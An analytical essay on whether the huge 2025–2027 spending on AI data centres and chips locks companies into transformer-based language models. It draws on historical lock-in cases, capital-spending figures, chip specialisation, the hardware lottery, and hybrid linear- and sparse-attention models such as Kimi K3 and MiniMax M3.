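Tushman and Anderson's distinction explains only part of this, because the change devalued similar skills at IBM and Digital. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of two technological breaks in cancer drug research, argues that it also matters whether established firms can acquire the new skills. IBM bought them from suppliers, which let it switch quickly but did not protect its profits.

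For today's AI companies, a successor to the transformer that trains on the same chips would mostly be competence-enhancing, but a method that needed little computing power would be competence-destroying, because it would devalue their skill in running huge chip clusters.

### What separates lock-in from abandonment

| What firms bought | How specialised it was | Rival, and who paid to improve it | What happened | How long it took |
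|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Completely | Other reactor types; a few governments | Light water became dominant | Under ten years from the first US civilian plant (1957) to the rush of orders |
| Lisp machines | Designed for one language | Workstations; buyers of technical computers | Customers abandoned them | Seven years from the first companies to the first bankruptcy |
| Fibre networks | Routes fixed, equipment movable | No outside rival; better fibre and equipment | Owners failed, routes stayed in use | Three years of boom, then a decade or more of reuse |
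| Minicomputers | Makers' own designs and software | Personal computers; a mass market | Makers switched or lost their independence | About 17 years from IBM's launch to the sale of Digital |

Neither specialisation nor total spending distinguishes the technologies that lasted from those that were abandoned. Light-water reactors and Lisp machines were both nearly useless for any other purpose, yet light-water reactors took over their industry while Lisp machines vanished. Customers had spent far more on minicomputers than on Lisp machines, and they gave up both.

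The best single predictor of how a rival technology fared in these cases is whether someone outside the established market was paying to improve it while it was still worse. Engineers who had no interest in AI paid for better workstations, and office workers and households paid for better personal computers. Graphics chips later reached AI by a similar route, after years of sales to video game players. Reactors had no such outside market, so an alternative design needed government support. Britain continued to fund its gas-cooled reactors and kept them, while France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water. This suggests that a sponsored rival lasts only as long as its sponsor is willing to support it.

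How long equipment lasts is another possible explanation, because reactors run for decades and computers for only a few years. It can't explain why utilities kept choosing light water for new plants, or why Britain and France ended up with different reactors. Still, four cases are too few to separate the two influences properly, and a rival probably needs both its own income and customers who are due to buy again.

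These cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Cowan used nuclear power to illustrate a theory of lock-in, and Phillips chose the AI companies of the 1980s partly because so many of them failed. Fewer studies cover industries in which heavy investment went to the best technology and nothing dramatic followed, and including those industries would make lock-in look rarer.

Rivals that nobody developed would have the opposite effect, but they leave almost no evidence. In the 1950s American engineers also considered the aqueous homogeneous reactor, in which the fuel is dissolved in water. No utility ran one commercially, so there are no operating records to compare with those of light-water reactors.

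## How much of the AI build-out could serve a different kind of AI?

The market research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Five are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). How far this spending commits them to LLMs depends on how much of what they buy is useful only for LLMs.

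### What the money buys

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reported over $210 billion of combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

These totals also cover ordinary cloud computing and businesses that have little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. TrendForce puts worldwide AI server revenue at about $479 billion in 2026. Even if the nine companies had bought every AI server in the world, those servers would make up only half of their spending. Many of the buildings and power systems in the other half are for AI too, however.

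Higher prices explain part of the growth. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. This is partly because customers are buying larger systems and partly because parts, especially memory, are scarce. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (May 2026) attributes about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft then planned to spend to rising component costs.

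TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe, because 68% of the October forecast is just over $1 trillion, about what TrendForce expects the whole world to spend on servers that year.

### How the companies pay for it

Most of the money still comes from the companies' own operations. In the year to September, the four that Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after their capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. But in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in.

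*Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) says that infrastructure costs are forcing some of Microsoft's rivals to raise more money from capital markets. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) puts the combined borrowings of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet at about $430 billion.

Some suppliers want cloud companies to pay in advance for scarce parts, which moves spending to an earlier year. But Oracle plans to use prepayments from its customers and credit from its suppliers to reduce what it has to pay up front, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same five companies' filings.

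The report also finds that the five have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, $1.3 trillion on future leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases. Some of this is for Meta's consumer hardware and for films, music and other content. Leung argues that such promises aren't debt, but they are binding contracts, some lasting up to 30 years.

### From grid connections to single-model chips

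The assets that would be easiest to use for another kind of AI also tend to last longest.

| Asset | How long it lasts | What it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connections | Decades | Any kind of computing, and some other industries |
| Buildings and cooling | 7 to 40 years in Google's accounts | Any hardware within their limits on power and heat |
| Networks between chips | About six years | Any method that spreads work over many chips |
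| General AI chips | Disputed: one to six years | Most kinds of neural network |
| Transformer-only chips | The same, if companies keep using transformers | Many different transformers |
| Single-model chips | Until the model is out of date | One model |

Power is the scarcest of these. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it, so some companies install gas turbines on site. A site with a working grid connection would be valuable to developers of almost any method that needs computers.

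Buildings are slightly more specialised. OpenAI's newest system takes up two racks and draws about 160 kilowatts. A building that can cool it could also hold machines that need less cooling, but upgrading a building with weaker cooling would require expensive alterations.

The fast links between chips matter only to methods that make many chips work on one problem. They are a small part of the cost, about 10% in OpenAI's system. OpenAI bought more capacity than current models need in case future ones are much larger.

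General AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in almost any neural network. Engineers can also program them for new designs. The chips are much less suited to methods that take many small steps in sequence or access memory in an unpredictable order.

The start-up Etched makes a narrower chip. Schilling (2026) describes it in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* as the transformer architecture cast directly in silicon. It can run many different transformers, but a company that moved to another architecture would need other chips. Even some transformers may run inefficiently. Shan and colleagues point out that the chip does its arithmetic on a very large grid, and that some models have dimensions that don't fit the grid neatly.

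Taalas makes the most specialized chips, with one model's weights fixed in the silicon. A customer who wants a different model has to buy different chips, even if the new model is also a transformer. The high price of memory could make such designs more attractive, since weights built into the circuit don't have to be stored in memory. TrendForce mentions hardwiring a model's architecture into chips as one way for cloud companies to cope with the memory shortage.

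So far, companies have spent little on chips this narrow. By June 2026, Etched had $1 billion in signed sales contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*), about a thousandth of what the nine cloud companies are spending this year. Investors expect much more, and in August they valued Etched at $21 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*).

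### Does a custom chip have to be narrow?

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said it was built from the ground up for LLMs. The chip is for inference (running trained models), not training. If companies that design their own chips always made them this specialized, their spending on chips would increasingly tie them to their current models.

Jalapeño is more flexible than the announcement suggests. In OpenAI's laboratory, Shan and colleagues saw it run OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI had no code for the form of attention that DeepSeek R1 uses, so its coding tool, Codex, wrote the code without help from the specialist engineers. The chip also ran the video game Doom and a simulation of fluid flow.

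OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the design broad. During inference, a chip first processes the prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. Using separate chips for the two stages can be more efficient, but only if the balance between the stages stays the same. That balance shifts during the day, and it changed a great deal when models began to reason at length and then to work as agents. With two kinds of chip, one kind would often sit idle, so OpenAI chose a single chip that does both.

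This evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied the performance figures, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests. All three language models are transformers, and running Doom shows only that engineers can program the chip for other tasks, not that a different kind of AI would run well on it. Jalapeño is fastest with 4-bit numbers, which may not be precise enough for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A system that kept learning while in use might therefore need different hardware.

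Jalapeño also gives an idea of how long a new chip takes. Design began in the middle of 2024, the finished design went to the factory in November 2025, and most of the output is due at the end of 2027. That is about three and a half years from first plans to large volumes, a schedule Shan and colleagues consider extremely fast.

### How long do AI chips stay useful?

Google told investors that 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. Kshirsagar put the figure for AI chips at one to three years.

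They partly measure different things. A six-year-old chip may still work, but its owner might earn more by using the space and power for a newer one. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, produces 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation did at a similar stage of development in 2025.

Suppose the old chips in a data centre bring in $10 million a year, and the site can't get any more power. Then new chips come out that produce 5.4 times as much, and competition halves the price of the output. The old chips now earn $5 million a year, while new ones in their place would earn $27 million. The owner should replace the old chips, even though they still work, if the new ones cost less than $22 million a year. If the site has power to spare, the owner should keep the old chips and add the new ones, as long as the old ones still earn more than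 they cost to run.

Companies therefore replace chips sooner when power is scarce, but keep them longer when chips and memory are scarce, because replacements are expensive or unavailable. Power, chips and memory are all scarce at the moment. A chip life of one to three years looks too short while companies are struggling to get enough hardware, but it could prove right if the supply of chips and memory catches up with demand before the power grid does.

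We can't yet answer this question from Alphabet's accounts because so much of its equipment is new. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and recorded $22.0 billion of depreciation, the loss of value as assets age. Alphabet also had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service.

### How much is still to be chosen?

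TrendForce's growth rates imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025 ($957 billion divided by 2.06) and will spend about $1,531 billion in 2027 ($957 billion multiplied by 1.6). The three-year total is $2,953 billion, of which 52% falls in 2027 and would still be unspent if a better method appeared tomorrow.

Rising prices exaggerate this a little. TrendForce's figures for growth in AI server shipments, 32% and then 36%, imply that 2027 accounts for 44% of the servers shipped over the three years. But later servers are more powerful, so 2027's share of computing power would be higher.

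A bigger problem is that companies have already ordered much of what they will receive in 2027. Sean compares their purchase commitments as of the end of September 2026, but warns that the figures can't be meaningfully added together because each company counts differently.

- Amazon's contracts for property and equipment include $63.9 billion due in 2027, which is 29% of its planned capital spending for 2026.
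- Meta owes $121.4 billion in 2027, or 87% of the middle of its planned range for 2026. This includes rented cloud capacity and consumer hardware.
- Alphabet has promised $213.4 billion over the next 12 months, more than its whole capital budget for 2026. It counts the maximum it might have to pay where prices or volumes can vary, and includes energy and content.

If the nine have already ordered between 30% and 80% of what they will buy in 2027, only 10% to 36% of the three-year total is still uncommitted. Fast growth leaves room for a change of method, but much less than the annual figures suggest, and mainly from 2028 onwards.

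Some orders are more flexible than others. Many of Alphabet's long-term agreements, which run until 2032, reserve production capacity for equipment and components. A factory that has reserved capacity for Alphabet might be able to make a different chip, whereas a finished server can't be changed much.

### Would a new method strand the investment?

The stranded-capital argument is that companies will stay with LLMs because switching to another method would make too much of their equipment worthless. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, warns that long-term contracts could become a heavy burden if companies are wrong about technology or demand. The reply is that most of what these companies own could serve another method just as well.

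Which side is right depends on the new method. To estimate roughly how much it matters, we can split each $100 of spending into $45 for AI servers, $20 for networks and other servers, and $35 for land, buildings and power. The $35 follows Google's division of its spending, and the $45 is a little below the $50 maximum that TrendForce's figures imply for AI servers in 2026. The table shows the percentage of its original cost that each group might lose because of the change of method, leaving aside ordinary ageing. These percentages are assumptions.

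| New method | AI servers | Networks and other servers | Land, buildings and power | Share of all spending lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture on the same chips | 0–10% | None | None | 0–5% |
| Needs different chips | 50–90% | 0–25% | 0–10% | 23–49% |
| Needs a tenth of the compute | 0–90% | 0–23% | 0–45% | 0–61% |

In the first case, the only loss is that some chips would run the new architecture less efficiently. Hybrid models, which mix attention with other kinds of layer, already run on the same chips as ordinary transformers. Chips that can run only transformers, or only a single model, could lose all their value, but companies have bought too few of them to affect the total.

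The second case looks much worse, with a loss of up to $1.4 trillion on the three-year total, but the new chips would take years to arrive. If companies started designing them at the end of 2026 and worked as fast as OpenAI did on Jalapeño, they would get large numbers in mid-2030. By then, assuming a six-year life, servers bought in 2025 to 2027 would keep an average of 39% of their original value, and the loss would fall to between 9% and 21% of the original spending. With a three-year life, the servers would have no value left. The old chips could also keep running LLMs for customers who still wanted them. The loss would be larger if suitable chips already existed in another industry.

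In the third case, the loss depends almost entirely on demand. If people wanted no more AI than before, 90% of the capacity would stand idle. The loss would then total 61%, as shown in the table, assuming that idle AI servers become worthless, idle buildings and power connections lose half their value, and idle networks and other idle servers lose a quarter. If a tenfold fall in cost led people to use ten times as much AI, no capacity would stand idle. If they used about three times as much, the loss would be about 46%.

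Meta seems to expect demand to grow. It told investors that it would make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and raised the lower end of its spending plans for 2026. But that forecast is about improving an existing product, and demand might not grow as fast if a larger improvement came all at once.

The reply to the stranded-capital argument is therefore convincing for a new architecture and fairly convincing for a method that needs new chips. It is weakest for a method that needs little compute, because then even the general-purpose assets could lose their value. But a company couldn't avoid that loss by refusing to adopt the method, because its equipment would lose value anyway if rivals used the method to cut their prices. The company should then treat its past spending as a sunk cost and switch. The prospect of such a loss therefore gives companies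 more reason to avoid looking for the method than to reject it once somebody has found it.

Long contracts would make the third case worse. By the end of September, Meta had signed $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some for 30 years. Its lease on Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, starts in 2029 and lasts four years at first, with options to extend to 20. But Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are over.

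## Do today's chips and software decide which architectures can compete?

General-purpose AI chips can run most neural networks, but they run some much faster than others. A slow design costs more to test and more to run for customers, so researchers may drop it even if it would have done better on different hardware.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. GPUs suit neural networks because matrix multiplication (multiplying large tables of numbers) breaks down into small calculations, and a GPU can do thousands of these at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, does far fewer at once and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

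Suppose a new method needs only a tenth of the arithmetic of today's models, but GPUs perform its operations at a fiftieth of their usual speed. Training would take five times as long, and a company renting GPUs would sensibly reject it. On a chip that performed those operations at half the usual speed, training would take a fifth as long as it does today, but somebody would have to pay for the chip before anyone knew how good the method was. Hooker put the typical cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years. Chip designers need a use that will last more than three years, so they design for methods that already have a market.

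Hooker's main example is the history of neural networks. She dates backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, to 1963. Researchers combined it with networks designed for images in 1989, but deep networks were impractical to train on CPUs. Most parallel computers that companies built in the 1980s were for symbolic AI languages such as Lisp. The few neural-network chips of the 1990s had no consumer market to fund improved versions.

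The video game market then paid for the development of GPUs. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says GPUs could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thought the same thing could be happening to newer ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs. This made them harder to study, but nobody has shown that they would have outperformed other methods on suitable hardware. Hooker acknowledged that there is generally little evidence about how an idea would have done on other machines.

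### What failed when software moved between chips

A chip also needs software for each operation. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) measured how well that software moved from one type of chip to another.

They tested PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three libraries of ready-made functions that researchers use to build neural networks. They took 63 to 65 functions from each library, the 20 most used plus a random sample of the rest. They adapted the library's own tests for each function and ran them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU.

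| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

More than 80% of the PyTorch functions took over ten times as long on the TPU, and one that sorts numbers went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones.

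JAX ran well on the same TPU, so the chip can't explain most of PyTorch's trouble. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch's developers had added TPU support later, in a separate library. Across the three libraries, operations most often failed because nobody had written the code to run them on the chip being used.

These figures are dated. They come from PyTorch 1.12 and two generations of each chip, and Mince and colleagues note that their tests were much shorter than a normal training run. Developers have also written more software for TPUs since then. For example, *FlyWheel* (2026) presents attention code built for TPUs and cites two projects that let vLLM, a popular program for running language models, run on TPUs.

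AI is making this software easier to write, as when Codex wrote the missing attention code for OpenAI's chip. Kimi (2026), announcing the Kimi K3 model, reported that an early version did most of the K3 team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore needs a specialist engineer less than in 2023, although better code can't make up for circuits that a chip doesn't have.

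### The bitter lesson as a rival explanation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, explained the same history differently in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use ever more computation, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

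On this account, neural networks would have won eventually, and GPUs only made it happen sooner. Hooker says that microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so their speed doubled about every three years. Without GPUs, the delay might have been roughly 17 years, the time CPUs would have needed at that rate to match a 50-fold gain from GPUs. General-purpose chips now improve more slowly, so a method that suits today's hardware badly could be delayed much longer.

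The two explanations are mostly compatible. Sutton's is about which methods improve with more computation, and Hooker's is about which kinds of computation the available hardware runs efficiently. They differ on the prospects of a general method that would scale well but runs poorly on GPUs. If Sutton is right, it has a good chance in the long run, but if Hooker is right, researchers might never find out how good it is.

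We can't tell from the transformer who is right, because it is both a general method and an excellent match for GPUs. The models of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, since several developers have replaced most of the transformer's attention layers.

### How linear attention works

In ordinary attention, often called full attention, the network gives each token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs about 50 million, or a hundred times as many. The model also stores every key and value, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

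Linear attention leaves out the step that makes the weights add up to one. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the model do the multiplications in a different order. It can combine all the keys and values in one table as it reads, then multiply each query by that table. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so a text ten times as long takes only ten times the work.

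A table of two numbers shows the method and its weakness. Suppose a text says that Ann is in room 5 and Bob is in room 3. Ann's key is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). The model multiplies each key by its room number and adds the results to get the table (5, 3). To look up Ann, it multiplies the table by her key, which gives 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 5.

Next in the text, Ann moves to room 7. The simplest kind of linear attention would add 7 to the first number and put her in room 12. A refinement called the delta rule looks up the old answer first and adds only the difference, which gives (7, 3).

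Cara then arrives in room 10. Two numbers can't keep three people separate, so her key has to overlap with the others, say (0.6, 0.8). The lookup for Cara gives 6.6, which is 3.4 too low, so the model adds 3.4 times her key to the table, which becomes (9.04, 5.72). Cara's lookup now gives 10, but Ann's gives 9.04 instead of 7. Ordinary attention would have kept a separate entry for each person.

Real tables are much larger. Kimi K3 gives each attention head, the unit that does one lookup, a table of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head with keys and values of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, so its memory would be larger than the table after 64 tokens and over 15,000 times as large after a million. In practice the difference is smaller, because many recent models compress their stored keys and values.

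### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Because a fixed-size table loses details, developers usually keep some ordinary attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports tests of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. The linear layers use the delta rule and let old information fade at a separate rate for each row of the table. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier type of linear attention, uses one rate for the whole table.

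The team trained a full-attention model, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid with the new layers. Each had 48 billion parameters and was trained with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
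| Programming (EvalPlus) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Long texts (average of several tests) | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear matched or beat full attention on all five tests, though it lost on a few others. It was no faster with short prompts, but with a million tokens it processed the prompt 2.9 times as fast and generated text up to six times as fast. Its store of keys and values, which grows with the length of the text, was up to 75% smaller because only one layer in four has one.

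Linear attention didn't always outperform full attention. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse on long texts. In a smaller experiment in *Kimi Linear*, a model with only one full-attention layer in 16 predicted new text slightly worse than one with full attention in every layer.

Moonshot ran these tests on its own design, but the comparison looks careful. In a related experiment across several model sizes, the team tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, which should have favoured full attention. The larger uncertainty was whether the result would hold in a model many times bigger.

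Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is strong evidence that a model using mostly linear attention can come close to the best in the world. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 linear layers among its 93 attention layers. At release, it trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that Kimi tested. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of the previous model, K2. That figure covers several changes to the design, data and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of linear attention.

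Moonshot replaced its full-attention layers in stages. Chen and colleagues report that, according to a Moonshot researcher, K3 kept 24 of them because the company hadn't found anything better and didn't want to change too much at once. In November 2026, K3.1 Pro replaced those 24 with sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens. Raschka's layer counts imply that no layer in K3.1 Pro attends to the whole of a long text.

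Other developers have made similar choices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Kimi's linear layers in the same ratio. Its developers chose these layers after the layers scored about two to six percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet in mathematics experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 mixes Gated DeltaNet with full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models rely mainly on Mamba-2 layers, which also have a fixed-size memory. Mamba-2 on its own failed all three of the small memory tests in *Kimi Linear*, so the few attention layers in Nemotron 3 are probably important.

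Whether such models still count as transformers depends on the definition, which could affect a public bet on whether transformers will still lead in January 2027. If a transformer must use full attention in every layer, the lock-in has already ended.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

Another Chinese company, MiniMax, had moved in the opposite direction. Its early large models were hybrids that used an older type of linear attention, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention. The head of its pre-training team explained the decision in a post that month.

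The first reason was quality. According to Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team found a way to measure this weakness and reduced it, but couldn't be sure that no others remained.

The second reason was software. Many kinds of linear attention left much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused because they spent so long moving data to and from memory. They were also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and engineers still had to work out how to reuse stored results when a new request began with the same text as an earlier one.

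LMSYS (2025) read the decision as a pragmatic response to immature tools rather than a rejection of efficient attention, and later events mostly support this. By July 2026, Moonshot had contributed code to vLLM that reuses stored results with K3's linear layers. However, Chen and colleagues explain that vLLM saves a copy of the table every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so its memory use still grows with the length of the text.

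Sun considered evaluating an architecture a bigger obstacle than designing one. The difficulty of evaluation gives full attention an advantage that has little to do with chips. Developers already know its weaknesses, but they may discover a replacement's only after they have paid for a large model. The computing needed to detect a difference between the two also rises steeply as tasks get harder.

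MiniMax then changed course again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). This method keeps all the earlier keys and values but reads only selected blocks of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that, in a test model with 109 billion parameters, the method cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 for texts of a million tokens. The method performed about as well as full attention on most tests but was somewhat worse at finding information in long texts.

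Sparse attention was also easier to adopt. MiniMax built it onto the form of attention that most leading open models already use, so other developers should be able to add it with few changes.

### Text diffusion

Ordinary language models produce one token at a time, but text-diffusion models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, start with a passage of masked or random tokens and improve many of them at each step until the passage is finished.

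Diffusion models suit GPUs well because they work on many tokens each time the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory. A model that produces one token at a time does relatively little arithmetic per fetch, which leaves more of the chip's capacity idle. The advantage of diffusion is greatest when serving a single user, since a busy server can already keep its chips occupied by answering many people at once.

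Most text-diffusion models still consist of transformer layers and learn by predicting text, but they change part of the training recipe. A hybrid such as K3 instead changes part of the architecture and leaves the training recipe mostly the same.

### Built to fit the chips

The success of hybrid architectures counts against a strong version of the hardware lottery, in which today's chips would have kept full attention in place. But the hybrids' designers worked hard to make them run well on those chips.

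In linear attention, each update to the table depends on the one before, so a GPU that processed tokens one at a time would waste most of its capacity. To avoid this, engineers divide the text into chunks, process the tokens inside each chunk together with matrix multiplications, and pass the table from one chunk to the next.

Moonshot also restricted the mathematics of its linear layers. They update the table using a special case of a more expressive general form, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to run in parallel. The restriction removes about three matrix multiplications and halves the number of calculations in another slow step. *Kimi Linear* mainly compares the two forms on speed, so we don't know how much quality, if any, the general form would have added on chips that could run it quickly.

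Chips also influence which sparse methods succeed. In 2020, Hooker pointed out that researchers could remove many individual weights from a neural network without doing much harm, but that the scattered gaps did little to improve efficiency on existing chips. The sparse methods that have succeeded work with larger pieces. MiniMax's attention selects whole blocks of tokens. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks (16 of 896). It uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, but those parameters form large tables that GPUs can multiply efficiently.

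Chips have therefore shaped the new architectures more than they have protected the old one. Developers can replace attention with anything they can express mostly as matrix multiplication. This constraint is real but fairly loose, since it has allowed several quite different designs within about a year.

### Methods that have not had a fair test

This evidence doesn't extend to methods that can't be rewritten in that form. In a spiking neural network, units send brief pulses only when their input passes a threshold, as nerve cells do, and most are inactive at any moment. This saves energy only if the chip can skip the inactive units, and GPUs are poor at skipping work in irregular patterns. Hooker listed chips modelled on the brain among projects that struggle to get funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

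She also noted that the human brain runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver and learns through local changes, without the network-wide updates of backpropagation. This shows that a very different and much more efficient kind of intelligence is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build one or that current spiking networks are a step towards it.

A fair test would resemble the Kimi Linear experiment. Researchers would train a spiking network and a transformer on the same data at several sizes, tune both equally carefully, and report the amount of arithmetic separately from the time and cost. If the spiking network learned more per operation and its lead grew with size, researchers would have a good case for building chips to suit it. If it learned less, its slowness on GPUs would not have been hiding an advantage. No one has published such a comparison near the scale of K3,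 and running one on GPUs would be expensive for the reason Hooker gave.

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the architectures of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that were ahead of K3. They might use full attention, a hybrid or something not yet described publicly. We therefore can't infer from K3's deficit whether linear attention still hurts performance at the frontier, because differences in data, training methods and computing power could explain the deficit just as well.

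## Does the spending starve rival approaches, and who would adopt one that worked?

Google DeepMind's safety plan gives three reasons to expect that no rival will soon displace the current paradigm, which it defines broadly as learning and search at growing scale.

The first is a head start in money and skills. Developers have made expensive commitments to data centres and chips, which Shah and colleagues expect a new paradigm to use less efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a large workforce in current methods. The second is that investors have less reason to fund alternatives while the current paradigm keeps producing results, since alternatives are riskier, take longer and could strand existing assets. The third is that the current paradigm has no close competitor. Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs might push some money towards cheaper methods, and that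 a change of paradigm would force them to rethink their safety plans.

The point about equipment is weak against any rival that uses neural networks, because most of the build-out could serve it too. Skills also move more easily than the argument suggests. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures counts over 40 founders of new AI laboratories who came from DeepMind. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), one researcher says he gave up his studies after more than seven years of work on LLMs because he thought only applications were left. He then founded a company to build AI that can navigate a world. But skill in training large models would be much less useful for a method that made little use of learning, which is one of the few examples Shah and colleagues give of a truly different paradigm.

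### How narrow has AI research become?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) looked for early signs of lock-in among 1.84 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. The researchers picked out the AI papers, used software to sort them into topics by shared words, and measured diversity in three ways.

One measure tracks how evenly papers are spread over topics, and another also accounts for how different the topics are. Both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. A third measure does not depend on how many papers each topic has, so it would stay high even if nearly everyone worked on deep learning and only a few people worked on very different ideas. It rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. So diversity had stopped growing by 2020, but the evidence that it had fallen was weaker.

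Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that company research was less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies did more work on language, images and computing infrastructure, and less on symbolic methods. After allowing for how much each organisation published, companies still scored lower on diversity in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, so commercial ownership can't be the whole explanation.

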